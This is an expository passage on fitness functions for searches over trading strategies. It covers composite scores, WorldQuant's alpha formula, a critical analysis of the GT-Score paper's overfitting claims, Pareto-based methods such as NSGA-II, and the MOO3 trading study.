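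Some fitness functions penalize complexity because a long enough rule can fit any price history. Kostadinov gave longer rules lower scores, but the rules often kept growing. Rejecting any new rule above a maximum size worked better for him. Even then, some short rules that did well in-sample failed on new data. This can happen because a rule's length doesn't reflect how many versions of it the search tried, as with the seasonal rules described earlier.

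### How the combining rule changes the winner

*Evolutionary search over a million strategy configs, and the overfitting trap*, a personal write-up of one such search, gives a simple example of a weighted sum:

Fitness = 0.4 × Sharpe ratio + 0.3 × win rate + 0.3 × (1 − maximum drawdown)

According to the write-up, the Sharpe ratio rewards return per unit of risk, the win rate rewards consistency, and the drawdown term penalises strategies that do well until one disastrous month. The Sharpe ratio has a weight of 40%, but it can count for more of the result than that because it can be 2 or more, while win rate and drawdown lie between 0 and 1.

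Suppose strategy A has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, a win rate of 45% and a drawdown of 40%, while strategy B has 1.2, 60% and 10%. A scores higher, 1.115 to 0.93. If we divide the Sharpe ratio by 3 to bring it closer to the range of the other terms, B scores higher, 0.61 to 0.58. B also scores higher if we use monthly Sharpe ratios instead of annual ones, which divides them by 3.46. The ranking changes only because the Sharpe ratio is scaled differently.

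A term's influence on the score is its weight multiplied by how much it varies between candidates. Suppose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population, win rates 0.05 and drawdowns 0.10, and the three are uncorrelated. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, these become 0.20, 0.015 and 0.03. The Sharpe ratio then accounts for 97% of the variance in scores, so the search in effect ranks candidates by Sharpe ratio alone.

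Noise adds to that variation. The write-up's search scores each candidate on five weeks, including the crash of March 2020 and a quiet week in July 2021. Testing across different conditions is sensible, but an annualised Sharpe ratio from five weeks of data has a standard error of about 3.2. Multiplying that by 0.4 gives about 1.3, more than twice the 0.6 that the other two terms can contribute together. The write-up calls these weeks held-out, and they are excluded from training each candidate's model, but the search uses them to select candidates, so they are in-sample for the search.

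Kostadinov recommends normalising the terms before adding them. One method scores the best candidate 1 and the worst 0 on each measure, and the rest in proportion between them. A candidate's score therefore depends on which others are in the population. If Sharpe ratios run from 0 to 2 and only the Sharpe term is rescaled, A beats B by 0.715 to 0.69. If a candidate with a Sharpe ratio of 4 joins the population, B beats A by 0.57 to 0.515. Using the candidates' ranks instead limits the effect of such outliers but discards how far apart they are.

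A designer can also combine measures without adding them. The table applies five rules to the same two strategies.

| Combining rule | Strategy A | Strategy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, annual Sharpe ratio | 1.115 | 0.93 | A |
| Weighted sum, Sharpe ratio divided by 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 | B |
| Product: Sharpe × win rate × (1 − drawdown) | 0.54 | 0.65 | B |
| Hard gate: drawdown of at most 25%, then rank by Sharpe | rejected | 1.20 | B |
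| Threshold penalty: Sharpe − 5 × (drawdown above 25%) | 1.25 | 1.20 | A |

In a weighted sum, a high enough Sharpe ratio can make up for any drawdown. A product makes this harder, because a term close to zero pulls the whole score towards zero. The ranking from a product also doesn't depend on the units of its terms, since dividing every Sharpe ratio by 3 just divides every score by 3. In a ratio such as total return over average loss, small equal percentage changes in either number have about the same effect, although Kostadinov worries that the larger number will dominate. With his figures of $50,000 and $250, a 2% rise in the return and a 2% cut in the average loss each raise the ratio from 200 to about 204. But multiplying a negative return by a negative t-statistic gives a positive score, so a designer who uses a product has to handle losing strategies separately.

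A high return can't compensate for failing a hard gate. Quantiacs' *Competition filters*, the entry rules for a strategy contest, require an in-sample Sharpe ratio above 0.7. But gates give a search little guidance. A 25% limit on drawdown doesn't distinguish a drawdown of 26% from one of 90%, or 24% from 2%. If every candidate in the first generation fails, the search has no basis for choosing parents.

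A penalty above a threshold keeps some of that guidance, but someone must choose its size. In the table, A wins with a penalty coefficient of 5 and would lose with 6. *Robustness Features*, documentation for the simulation library quantammsim, lists typical turnover-penalty coefficients that span a hundredfold range, from 0.001 to 0.1. Every rule in the table requires deciding how much return is worth a given amount of risk, although Pareto methods, which keep the objectives separate, postpone that decision until after the search.

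### From early composites to WorldQuant's formula

Composite scores for evolved trading rules go back to the 1990s. Edward Tsang and colleagues built EDDIE, a genetic programming system whose FGP version predicted whether a price would rise by a chosen amount within a chosen period. Its fitness function was a weighted sum:

Fitness = w₁ × RC − w₂ × RMC − w₃ × RF

RC is the share of predictions that were correct, RMC is the share of real opportunities the rule missed, and RF is the share of its buy signals that were wrong. A user more worried about bad trades than missed ones could raise w₃ to get fewer but more reliable signals.

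Becker and Seshadri (2003) added a penalty for complex rules and tried scoring each rule by how consistently it did well across sub-periods instead of by its total return. They reported monthly rules for the S&P 500 that beat buy-and-hold on later data after trading costs. Lohpetch and Corne extended this work to weekly and daily trading, and found it harder to beat buy-and-hold with daily rules.

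WorldQuant, an investment firm, runs a platform called BRAIN on which outside users submit alphas, formulas that rank shares by expected return. *WorldQuant Introduction*, a set of personal notes on the platform, gives its fitness formula:

Fitness = Sharpe ratio × √( |Returns| / max(Turnover, 0.125) )

An alpha with a Sharpe ratio of 2, an annual return of 16% and a daily turnover of 25% scores 1.6. Halving its turnover to 12.5% raises the score to 2.26, but any further reduction adds nothing.

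The formula also rewards volatility. The Sharpe ratio here is the return divided by its standard deviation, so doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged but raises fitness by 41%. BRAIN measures returns as a fraction of the invested amount, so larger positions don't help, but choosing more volatile shares can. In *101 Formulaic Alphas*, Kakushadze, Lauprete and Tulchinsky (2015) published 101 formulas used in real trading and found that their returns were strongly correlated with volatility and had no significant dependence on turnover. If that holds more widely, a search can raise its BRAIN score by favouring volatile alphas, and can cut turnover without losing much return before costs.

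*AgonAlpha* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to search for alphas under these rules. The models write candidates in batches of 16. The system tests each batch on BRAIN, discards the lower-scoring half, revises the rest and repeats until one is left. It ranks candidates by the absolute value of the platform's score and reverses the sign of a negative winner, so every formula gets two chances to score well. Five of the researchers submitted 60 alphas, and 17 received BRAIN's top grade.

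The best alpha had a fitness of 9.50, from a Sharpe ratio of 3.48 and a return of 93%. All five alphas that the paper describes in detail, including this one, had a turnover between 5% and 10%. This is below the 12.5% floor, so their fitness depended only on the Sharpe ratio and the return. The formula does not include drawdown. Two of the five had similar Sharpe ratios, 2.52 and 2.32, but the first had twice the drawdown, 13.9% against 6.9%. Its fitness was still 39% higher, mostly because its return was 30% instead of 18%.

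The formula doesn't include consistency either. A second language model reviews each alpha and issues a warning if its best year scored more than five times its worst. By annual fitness, three of the five alphas exceed that ratio, including the highest-scoring one, which got 2.59 in 2020 and 18.28 in 2021. The warning is advisory and doesn't lower an alpha's score.

BRAIN applies hard gates to submissions, for example on the Sharpe ratio and on similarity to earlier alphas. One candidate with a fitness of 0.45 failed four of these gates, but the search kept it as a parent, and the 9.50 alpha is among its descendants. Applying the gates to parents too would have eliminated this candidate and its descendants.

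These figures all come from 2019 to 2023, the same period on which the search ranked its candidates. Ye and colleagues argue that an outside evaluator is a stronger test for their purposes than holding back some of the data, because they can't change BRAIN's data, costs or grading. That protects against researchers adjusting the test to suit their results, but not against selecting alphas that did well in that period by chance. All the submitted alphas then entered BRAIN's out-of-sample tracking, which is the better test of whether they work.

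### Current practice

Most of the methods Yu and colleagues reviewed for finding share-ranking formulas use simpler objectives than these. They still optimise the raw information coefficient, its rank version or similar backtest statistics. The information coefficient is the correlation, across shares, between a formula's scores and the returns that follow. The usual measure of its consistency, ICIR, is the average coefficient divided by its standard deviation over time, so it resembles a Sharpe ratio for forecasts.

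The survey sorts the methods into eight families and rates how explicitly each deals with the reliability of its fitness function. None gets the highest rating for this, although several get it for how they generate candidates. Yu and colleagues consider this imbalance the main bottleneck, because a better generator with a noisy score may just find spurious patterns faster.

It is also hard to show that one search method is better than another. *FactorBench* ran several methods on five markets, with three random seeds each. For long-only portfolios, the differences between the methods' average Sharpe ratios were often smaller than the variation between markets. Every method had a positive long–short Sharpe ratio on large US shares, but several had negative ratios in Hong Kong, mainland China or Britain. A new fitness function may therefore look better only because of the market it was tested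 on.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EVOQUANT*, combine several of the rules described above. Their system starts from an existing strategy. A language model diagnoses its weaknesses and proposes edits, and a separate program, the verifier, tests each edited version. The verifier first applies hard gates. A candidate must make a minimum number of trades, keep its drawdown under a limit, run without errors and stay reasonably close to the strategy it modifies. The verifier then ranks the remaining candidates by

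Q = w_v ΔS_val + w_o ΔS_oos + w_r ΔR_oos − λ_d P_dd − λ_g P_gap − λ_s P_stress

ΔS and ΔR are the changes in Sharpe ratio and return compared with the current strategy, on validation data (val) or out-of-sample data (oos). The three penalties are for a deeper drawdown, a gap between validation and out-of-sample results, and poor performance in stress tests, which raise fees, delay trades or slightly alter the settings. A candidate replaces the current strategy only if its score exceeds a threshold that adapts during the search. The most common reason for rejection was too few trades.

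Mao and colleagues tested the system on four strategies for Chinese shares and three for Bitcoin, using daily prices from 2020 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio in the test period rose for all seven. By their strategy-by-strategy results, the average went from −0.66 to 0.30. (The abstract gives −0.298 to 0.538, which is closer to the average for the four share strategies.)

They also removed or replaced parts of the system on one strategy, which buys shares when trading volume jumps. The full system raised the strategy's Sharpe ratio by 0.98. The gain fell to 0.05 with a fixed threshold for accepting edits, and to 0.65 with random edits instead of the language model's targeted ones. This suggests that the rule for accepting candidates matters more than the method of generating them.

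However, other tests of the same strategy weaken that conclusion. The full system's gain was 0.05 when Mao and colleagues moved the dates separating the training, validation and test periods, and 0.04 when they used only data from 2020 to 2023. Changing the dates therefore had about as large an effect as replacing the acceptance rule.

The search also used the test period. The language model's prompt for diagnosing a strategy includes the strategy's Sharpe ratio in that period, and the verifier's gates and score both use out-of-sample results. Some of the improvement may therefore come from selecting on test results. The score has no term for the number of candidates tried, but Mao and colleagues plan to add the deflated Sharpe ratio to their acceptance rule.

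## The GT-Score: its formula, its experiment and what the results show

The GT-Score (Golden Ticket Score) is a composite fitness function that combines return, statistical significance, consistency and downside risk. It multiplies its terms together, so the designer has no weights to set. Sheppert (2026) argues in *The GT-Score* that such a score can reduce overfitting during the search, whereas most statistical corrections adjust the winning strategy's results afterwards.

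Sheppert compared the GT-Score with three ordinary objectives on 15 years of US share prices. In the main test, strategies chosen by the GT-Score kept about twice as large a fraction of their in-sample return on new data as those chosen by the other objectives. They did not earn noticeably more on that data, so the claim that the GT-Score reduces overfitting depends on whether this fraction is a good measure of it.

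### The formula and a worked case

The score is

GT = μ × ln(z) × r² / σ_d

Here μ is the strategy's mean return per trade, r² measures how steadily it made its money, and σ_d is its downside deviation. The significance term z measures the strategy's lead over buying and holding the same share:

z = (μ − μ_m) / (σ/√N)

μ_m is the mean buy-and-hold return per observation, σ is the standard deviation of the strategy's returns, and N is the number of trades.

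Sheppert uses the logarithm of z so that a very large z doesn't dominate the score. The logarithm is zero when z is 1, so the formula would give a score of zero to a strategy that beats the benchmark by only one standard error. When z is 1 or less, a penalty replaces the formula. Sheppert's algorithm minimises a loss, so the table reverses the signs to make higher scores better.

| z | Score |
|---|---|
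| Above 1 | μ × ln(z) × r² / (σ_d + 0.000001) |
| Above 0, up to 1 | −100 × (1 − e^(z − 1)) |
| 0 or below | −100 − 100 × (1 − e^(z − 1)) |

A z of 0.5 gives −39, and a z of −1 gives −186. Candidates that pass the gate usually score a fraction of 1, so a profitable one outranks every candidate that fails. Any candidate with fewer than 50 trades also receives a large penalty, because means and standard deviations from small samples are unstable.

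Suppose a strategy earns 0.4% per trade on average and the benchmark earns 0.1%. The strategy has made 100 trades, with a standard deviation of 2%, a downside deviation of 1.2% and an r² of 0.9. The standard error of the mean is 2%/√100, or 0.2%, so z is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.2 = 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and the GT-Score is 0.4 × 0.405 × 0.9/1.2 = 0.12.

The next table changes only the number of trades.

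| Trades | z | GT-Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 2.12 | 0.23 |
| 400 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

Each doubling of the number of trades adds about 0.10 to the score, even though the trades are no better. Some reward for a longer record is reasonable, since 200 trades are stronger evidence than 100. But the reward is very steep near the gate, where a strategy with 100 trades scores almost seven times as much as one with 50.

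### The experiment

Sheppert used daily prices from January 2010 to December 2024 for the 50 largest companies in the S&P 500. The searches tuned the settings of three well-known technical rules. The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent price rises with recent falls to indicate whether a share is overbought or oversold. Moving average convergence divergence (MACD) follows trends by comparing a fast moving average with a slow one. Bollinger Bands mark a range around a moving average, and the rule is based on the expectation that a price outside the range will return to it.

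For each share and rule, the search tried 25 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best score. Sheppert ran this search with four objectives: the GT-Score, total profit, the Sharpe ratio and the Sortino ratio.

In the walk-forward study, the search optimised on four years of prices and tested the winner on the next two. A 30-day gap between the periods prevented information from leaking between them. Both windows then moved forward a year at a time, which gave nine splits.

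| Walk-forward objective | In-sample return | Validation return | Standard deviation of validation returns | Generalisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 50.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 0.365 |
| Sharpe ratio | 95.2% | 17.1% | 34.1% | 0.180 |
| Sortino ratio | 99.9% | 18.6% | 35.0% | 0.186 |
| Total profit | 100.9% | 19.0% | 35.4% | 0.188 |

The generalisation ratio is out-of-sample return divided by in-sample return. Sheppert calculates it from the averages, so the GT-Score's ratio is 18.5/50.7. This avoids a problem with ratios for single strategies, where an in-sample loss of 10% and an out-of-sample loss of 20% would give a ratio of 2, which looks excellent.

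A second study, which Sheppert calls a Monte Carlo analysis, repeated each search with 15 random seeds, giving 2,250 results per objective. Sheppert does not say how this study divided the data into training and test periods.

| Monte Carlo objective | In-sample return | Test return | Standard deviation of test returns | Generalisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 237.8% | 43.6% | 62.6% | 0.183 |
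| Sharpe ratio | 395.6% | 46.3% | 71.7% | 0.117 |
| Sortino ratio | 421.4% | 49.3% | 76.2% | 0.117 |
| Total profit | 428.0% | 49.5% | 76.2% | 0.116 |

Neither table includes the return from buying and holding the same shares, so readers can't tell whether any of the four objectives beat it. The paper also doesn't say when Sheppert ranked the companies by size. A ranking from near the end of the period would favour companies whose shares had already risen a lot, which would inflate the returns of any rule that mostly buys.

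### Why the generalisation ratio rose

Nearly all of the improvement in the GT-Score's ratio comes from lower in-sample returns. In the walk-forward study, its validation return was 18.5%, compared with an average of 18.2% for the other three objectives. If its in-sample return had equaled their average of 98.7%, its ratio would have been 0.19, about the same as theirs. In the Monte Carlo study, the GT-Score had the lowest test return of the four, but its ratio was still higher because its in-sample return was 43% below the others' average.

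Any objective other than profit tends to have this effect. Among the same 25 candidates, the most profitable has the highest in-sample return by definition, so choosing a different one, even at random, can only lower the denominator.

The walk-forward ratio also divides total returns over two years by total returns over four. Sheppert describes values closer to 1 as better, but a strategy that grew at the same rate throughout would score less than 0.5. For example, fixed settings that were never optimised and earned 9% a year would return 41% in four years and 19% in two. Their ratio would be 0.46, which is higher than the GT-Score's, and their validation return would be about the same as the GT-Score's.

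Sheppert reports no such control. One would be easy to add, for example by picking one of the 25 candidates at random or by using the textbook settings for each rule. Without it, the results can't show whether the search finds robust strategies or just optimises less.

The 50-trade minimum could have made some choices close to random. If none of the 25 candidates made 50 trades, and all received the same large penalty, their scores would have tied. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. In the Monte Carlo study, the GT-Score's strategies made an average of 32.4 trades in the test period. If that period lasted three years, the same rate would give about 43 trades in a four-year walk-forward training window, which is below the minimum. The walk-forward searches may have found settings that traded more often, so this is only a possible explanation.

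The paper concludes that the GT-Score "reduces overfitting by 98%". That figure is the relative increase in one ratio, from about 0.185 to 0.365, and doesn't mean that 98% of the overfitting disappeared. Converted to yearly rates, average returns for the three ordinary objectives fell from about 18.7% in-sample to 8.7% in validation, while those for the GT-Score fell from 10.8% to 8.9%. The gap between in-sample and validation returns was therefore about two percentage points instead of ten, but the validation returns were almost the same.

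Sheppert answers that the score is meant to improve reliability, and that a slightly lower return is an expected trade-off. This argument has some merit. A researcher who expects 10.8% a year and gets 8.9% will make better decisions than one who expects 18.7% and gets 8.7%. The second researcher might trust the backtest and borrow too much, or choose the strategy over a safer investment. But she could get the same benefit by searching for profit and discounting the winning strategy's in-sample return by about half, without changing the strategy.

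If the GT-Score is more reliable, its results on new data should also vary less. They did in the Monte Carlo study, where its test returns had a standard deviation of 62.6%, against 71.7% to 76.2% for the other functions. In the walk-forward study, its test returns varied slightly more than the others'.

### Whether out-of-sample returns differed

The average validation returns hide large differences between periods. The GT-Score beat the average of the other objectives in four of the nine splits, tied in one and trailed in four. Its largest lead was 5.5 percentage points, in 2017–2019, and its largest deficit was 7.9 points, in 2020–2022. The average difference is 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the data are consistent with no difference. The standard error is probably too small, because consecutive two-year validation windows share a year of prices.

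In the Monte Carlo study, Sheppert's paired tests showed statistically significant differences in test returns. The abstract reports the differences but omits that all three favour the ordinary objectives. The GT-Score's average return was 2.8 points lower than the Sharpe ratio's, 5.8 points lower than the Sortino ratio's and 6.0 points lower than total profit's.

Most of this shortfall comes from the RSI rule, where strategies chosen with the GT-Score returned 44.0% and those chosen for total profit returned 59.1%. With MACD and Bollinger Bands, the GT-Score's strategies also returned the least, but by less than two percentage points.

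The shortfall is less certain than the tests suggest. The 2,250 results for each objective come from 150 combinations of share and rule, each run 15 times on the same prices with a different seed. The seed changes only which 25 settings the search tries. If all 15 runs of each combination had given the same result, the t-statistic for the comparison with total profit would shrink from −5.2 to about −1.3. The true figure lies between the two, before allowing for the tendency of large US shares to move together. Sheppert treats the p-values as descriptive and puts more weight on the walk-forward results.

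### What the terms let through

The significance term does not adjust for the number of candidates the search has tried. A candidate with no real lead over the benchmark has a 16% chance of passing the gate of z = 1. Among 25 such independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.841²⁵, or about 99%. On average four pass, and the luckiest should have a z of about 2. To limit the chance of any false pass to 5%, the gate would have to be near 2.9.

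The 25 candidates in Sheppert's searches overlapped, so the true chance of a false pass was lower, though searching through thousands would raise it. Sheppert calls z a heuristic for guiding the search and warns against reading it as an exact test, partly because real trade returns include more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts. Even as a heuristic, a threshold of 1 does little to exclude lucky candidates, because most large searches will find a worthless one that passes. Among the worthless candidates that pass, the ln(z) term favours the luckiest.

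The GT-Score rewards frequent trading because it counts each trade as a separate observation. In the Monte Carlo test period, its strategies made 32.4 trades on average, compared with about 21 for the other objectives. Sheppert's code includes an alternative that divides the account's history into equal time periods and counts those instead. It chooses the number of periods by looking for a point where the variance of their returns stabilizes. This option would remove the direct reward for extra trades, but the published results don't use it.

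Frequent trading also costs more, and the main results leave out trading costs. When Sheppert subtracted up to 10 basis points (0.10%) for each purchase and each sale, the ranking of the objectives stayed largely the same. But the GT-Score already ranked last on test returns before costs. At 10 basis points, its 32.4 trades cost about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 4.2 for 21 trades, so it falls about 2.3 points further behind.

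Subtracting costs after the search also leaves the choice of strategy unchanged. In the worked case, a cost of 0.2% per completed trade would halve the average return to 0.2% and lower z to 0.5, so the strategy would fail the gate. A search that includes costs could therefore choose quite different settings.

Larger positions can also raise the score. In the worked case, doubling every position doubles μ, σ and σ_d but leaves the benchmark's return at 0.1%. That raises z from 1.5 to 1.75 and the score from 0.12 to 0.17, if r² doesn't change. This matters only for searches that can choose position sizes.

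When μ is negative, the risk term rewards downside risk instead of penalising it. This can happen on a falling share, where a strategy can lose money and still beat the benchmark. If the strategy loses 0.1% per trade while the benchmark loses 0.5%, and the other figures are those of the worked case, z is 2 and the score is −0.05. Doubling the downside deviation would improve the score to −0.03, and a less consistent record would also improve it. Any profitable candidate with a z above 1 would still rank higher, so the fault matters only when the search finds no such candidate. That was probably uncommon in a sample of large, successful companies.

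A strategy with no losing trades causes the opposite problem. Its downside deviation is zero, so the formula divides by 0.000001. With the other figures unchanged from the worked case, the score rises from 0.12 to about 1,460. A rule that sells only at a profit and holds on to its losing shares could avoid recording any losing trades if the backtest counts only completed trades. A strategy with hidden crash risk can also score well. If each month counts as one trade and the benchmark return is zero, the crash-free record described earlier scores about 7, some 60 times the worked case's score.

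Sheppert advises against using the score for strategies that trade rarely, or for those with very lopsided returns, which the downside term may penalise too heavily. The term penalises a strategy too lightly if its large losses haven't happened yet.

### An outside comparison

The closest thing to an independent test is *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026). The three work for Minerva, a commercial platform for optimising trading strategies. They compared the GT-Score with their own MinervaScore, which grades a strategy after the search has finished. They simulated 2,000 searches, each with between 20 and 5,000 candidates and five years of daily returns. Half of the searches included one candidate with a real edge, and the rest contained only noise. Each search selected its best in-sample candidate, which had a real edge in about 31% of cases.

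Santoni and colleagues then measured how often each score ranked a winner with a real edge above a lucky one. The GT-Score did so 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the MinervaScore and 98.8% for the deflated Sharpe ratio. They criticise the GT-Score for not correcting for the number of trials, but that made little difference in this setting. In the hardest setting, which had two years of data and weaker edges, the GT-Score's success rate fell to 80.6%. Only about 3% of the winners in that setting had a real edge, so the figure is based on around 30 strategies.

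This comparison doesn't test Sheppert's claim, because the GT-Score only graded finished strategies and never guided a search. Santoni and colleagues also used an approximation of the score, calculated from a series of returns instead of individual trades, with a benchmark of zero instead of buy-and-hold. They did not compare it with the ordinary Sharpe ratio, so it is unclear whether the GT-Score's extra terms improved the ranking. They cite no replication of Sheppert's experiment, although the code and processed results are public.

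### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would judge each objective by how much the strategies it selects earn on new data after costs, and by how much risk they take. Sheppert's tables don't give out-of-sample drawdowns, downside deviations or Sharpe ratios. The GT-Score is partly designed to limit downside risk, so it may have an advantage that Sheppert didn't measure. An objective that gave the same 18.5% return with half the drawdown would be a clear improvement, whatever its generalisation ratio.

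The experiment would also need the missing controls. If a random choice among the 25 candidates did as well as the GT-Score in both ratio and validation return, the formula would be adding nothing. A search for profit with the same 50-trade minimum would show how much of the effect comes from the minimum alone. Removing the significance, consistency and downside-risk terms one at a time would show how much each contributes.

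The size of the search should vary too. Testing 25 candidates leaves less room for overfitting than testing the thousands that a typical evolutionary search tries. If the GT-Score protects against selection luck, its out-of-sample lead over total profit should grow as the search gets larger. Sheppert reports that the dissertation behind the paper reached consistent conclusions with genetic algorithms and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. That suggests the pattern doesn't depend on random search, but the published experiment uses only one search size.

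Real share prices may not be enough to show whether the GT-Score beats the other objectives. Its lead over them had a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points across the nine walk-forward splits. Detecting a true lead of one point at two standard errors would take around 54 independent two-year periods. A test would therefore have to pool many markets that don't move together, or use simulated prices in which the researcher knows which candidates have a real edge.

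## Keeping the objectives separate instead of adding them up

A composite score, even an unweighted one such as the GT-Score, fixes how much extra return makes up for extra risk before the designer knows which strategies are available. She might accept a 40% drawdown to earn 20% a year if the safer strategies earn 9%, but not if one of them earns 18%.

Srinivas and Deb (1994) similarly objected to weighted sums in general. The result depends largely on the weights, and a solution that suits one designer may not suit another, or even the same designer once conditions change. A search that keeps the objectives separate lets the designer choose afterwards from the range of strategies it has found.

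### Dominance and the Pareto front

One strategy Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on any. The Pareto front is the set of strategies that no other strategy dominates. The table shows four strategies and their weighted-sum scores, return − w × drawdown, for three values of w.

| Strategy | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 0.5 |
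|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 16.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 12% | 20% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 9% | 5% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 10% | 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

B dominates D because it earns more and has a smaller drawdown. No strategy dominates A, B or C, so these three form the front.

The weighted sum never selects B, because B beats A only if w is above 0.4 and beats C only if w is below 0.2. The sum selects A if w is below about 0.31 and C if w is higher. Yet an investor who can tolerate a drawdown of 25% but not 40% might well want B.

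The course notes *Decision Methods and Models* call solutions like B "unsupported", meaning that they are on the front but no weighted sum selects them. In the MIT lecture *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, Alfaris points out that trying more weights doesn't help, and that evenly spaced weights often produce solutions bunched in a few parts of the front.

Some single scores avoid this weakness of weighted sums. For example, a hard gate that rejects drawdowns above 25%, followed by ranking on return, would select B. An investor can do better than B by splitting her money between A and C. If she put 43% in A and the rest in C, and rebalanced regularly, she would earn about 13.7% a year, with a drawdown of about 20% even if both strategies had their worst losses at the same time. But she can do this only if the search returns both A and C.

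### How NSGA-II finds a front

A designer could approximate a front by running a single-objective search many times with different weights. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) describes NSGA-II, an algorithm that finds many points on the front in one run. It changes how an evolutionary search ranks its population but leaves crossover and mutation unchanged.

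The algorithm starts with non-dominated sorting, which groups the candidates into fronts. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it and lists those it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then sets these aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominated. Those whose counts fall to zero form the second front, and so on. In the table, A, B and C are in the first front and D is in the second.

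Within a front, the algorithm ranks candidates higher if they have few close neighbours, as measured by crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the front by that objective, takes the gap between a candidate's two neighbours and divides it by the objective's range. The crowding distance is the sum of these fractions. The best and worst candidates on each objective get an infinite distance, which protects the ends of the front.

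Suppose the search also finds strategy E, with a return of 13% and a drawdown of 22%. B's neighbours are now C and E, so its crowding distance is 4/11 + 17/35, or 0.85. E's neighbours are B and A, so its crowding distance is 8/11 + 20/35, or 1.30. If the algorithm can keep only three of the four strategies in the first front, it keeps A, C and E.

Selection uses both front rank and crowding distance. Each generation, the algorithm pools N parents with their N offspring, sorts all 2N into fronts, and fills the N places in the next generation one front at a time, starting with the best. When a front is too large for the remaining places, the algorithm takes the candidates in it with the largest crowding distances. To choose parents, it draws two candidates at random and takes the one in the better front, or the less crowded one if they are in the same front.

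NSGA-II remains common in finance. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided NSGA-II Enhanced with Gray Relational Coefficient for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) applies a version of it to NASDAQ portfolios and notes that researchers have used NSGA-II to balance return and risk with goals such as liquidity and carbon footprint.

### MOO3: three objectives, then one score

Lohpetch and Corne claimed in the subtitle of *Multiobjective algorithms for financial trading* that "Multiobjective out-trades single-objective". Long, Kampouridis and Papastylianou (2025) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Multi-objective genetic programming-based algorithmic trading, using directional changes*. Their system, MOO3, combines genetic programming with NSGA-II.

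Each candidate in MOO3 is a rule for when to buy. It can use 28 ordinary technical indicators and 28 based on directional changes, which divide a price history into rises and falls of at least a set percentage instead of into days. The rule for selling is fixed, with a sale after a set number of days (1, 5 or 15) or as soon as the price has risen by a set amount (between 1% and 20%).

The search has three objectives. Total return is the combined profit of all trades divided by the first purchase price. Expected rate of return is the average return per trade. Risk is the standard deviation of returns per trade, so a fall in price that reverses before the sale doesn't affect it.

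A trader still needs one strategy, so Long and colleagues choose from the final front with a modified Sharpe ratio:

mSR = (TR + 1)ᵃ × (E + 1)ᵇ / (Risk + 1)ᶜ

TR, E and Risk are the three objectives, rescaled so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the front. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and express the trader's preferences.

This brings back a single score, with some of the same limits. If drawdown is the risk and return and risk each get a weight of 0.5, A and C from the table both score exactly 1, and B scores 0.94. No other split of the weight selects B either, even though the search kept it. Long and colleagues also tuned the selling rule separately for each set of weights, so in their experiment the trader's preferences affect the search before the final front exists.

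They tested MOO3 on daily prices from November 2010 to November 2020 for 100 shares and 10 indices from ten markets. The final searches used the first eight years and the test used the last two. For each price series and each of seven sets of weights, they ran MOO3 50 times and averaged the test results. They did the same for a single-objective search that used the modified Sharpe ratio directly as its fitness function. Each run had 500 candidates and 50 generations. Each purchase or sale cost 0.025%, with no slippage.

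| What the weights count | Mean total return, single score | Mean total return, MOO3 | Sharpe ratio, single score | Sharpe ratio, MOO3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Expected return | 29.5% | 48.3% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Risk | 3.2% | 15.2% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Total and expected return | 38.8% | 51.9% | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Expected return and risk | 11.9% | 29.5% | 0.57 | 1.03 |
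| Total return and risk | 40.1% | 41.6% | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| All three | 44.7% | 50.5% | 0.84 | 1.03 |

MOO3 had the higher mean return with all seven sets of weights, and the higher Sharpe ratio with six. Long and colleagues calculate the Sharpe ratio in an unusual way. They take the average return per trade for each of the 110 series, then divide the mean of those averages by their standard deviation. The result measures how evenly profits are spread across assets rather than how steady they are over time.

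One asset can change this ratio a lot. When the weights count only total return, MOO3's best series averages a 44% return per trade. Removing that series would raise the ratio from 0.66 to about 0.95, above the single score's 0.79. The 44% average is hard to reconcile with a rule that sells once the gain reaches a target of at most 20%, unless the price jumped far past the target in one day.

Long and colleagues compared the two methods' results with 21 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution. They corrected for running three tests with each set of weights. Ten differences are significant by the thresholds in their table, although they report nine in the text. Six of the ten are on measures that had no weight in the single score, and the other four come from the 12 tests on measures that did. For example, MOO3 had significantly higher total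 returns only where total return had no weight in the single score. MOO3 always had total return as an objective, so that comparison is weak evidence about the value of keeping objectives separate.

A second test supports MOO3 more strongly. It ranks all 14 versions of the two methods on each series, so it compares them on the same prices. On total return, the version of MOO3 that chose by total return had an average rank of 4.0, compared with 6.0 for the search that maximised total return directly. The adjusted p-value of 0.0002 overstates the evidence because half of the series are American and all cover the same two years.

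Surprisingly, a search with three objectives found more profitable rules than one that looked only for profit. Long and colleagues think that considering the conflict between objectives during training leads to better strategies. The improvement may instead come from NSGA-II keeping a more varied population, which would help even if the extra objectives had nothing to do with risk. A single-objective search that preserved variety in a similar way would separate the two explanations, but they did not run one.

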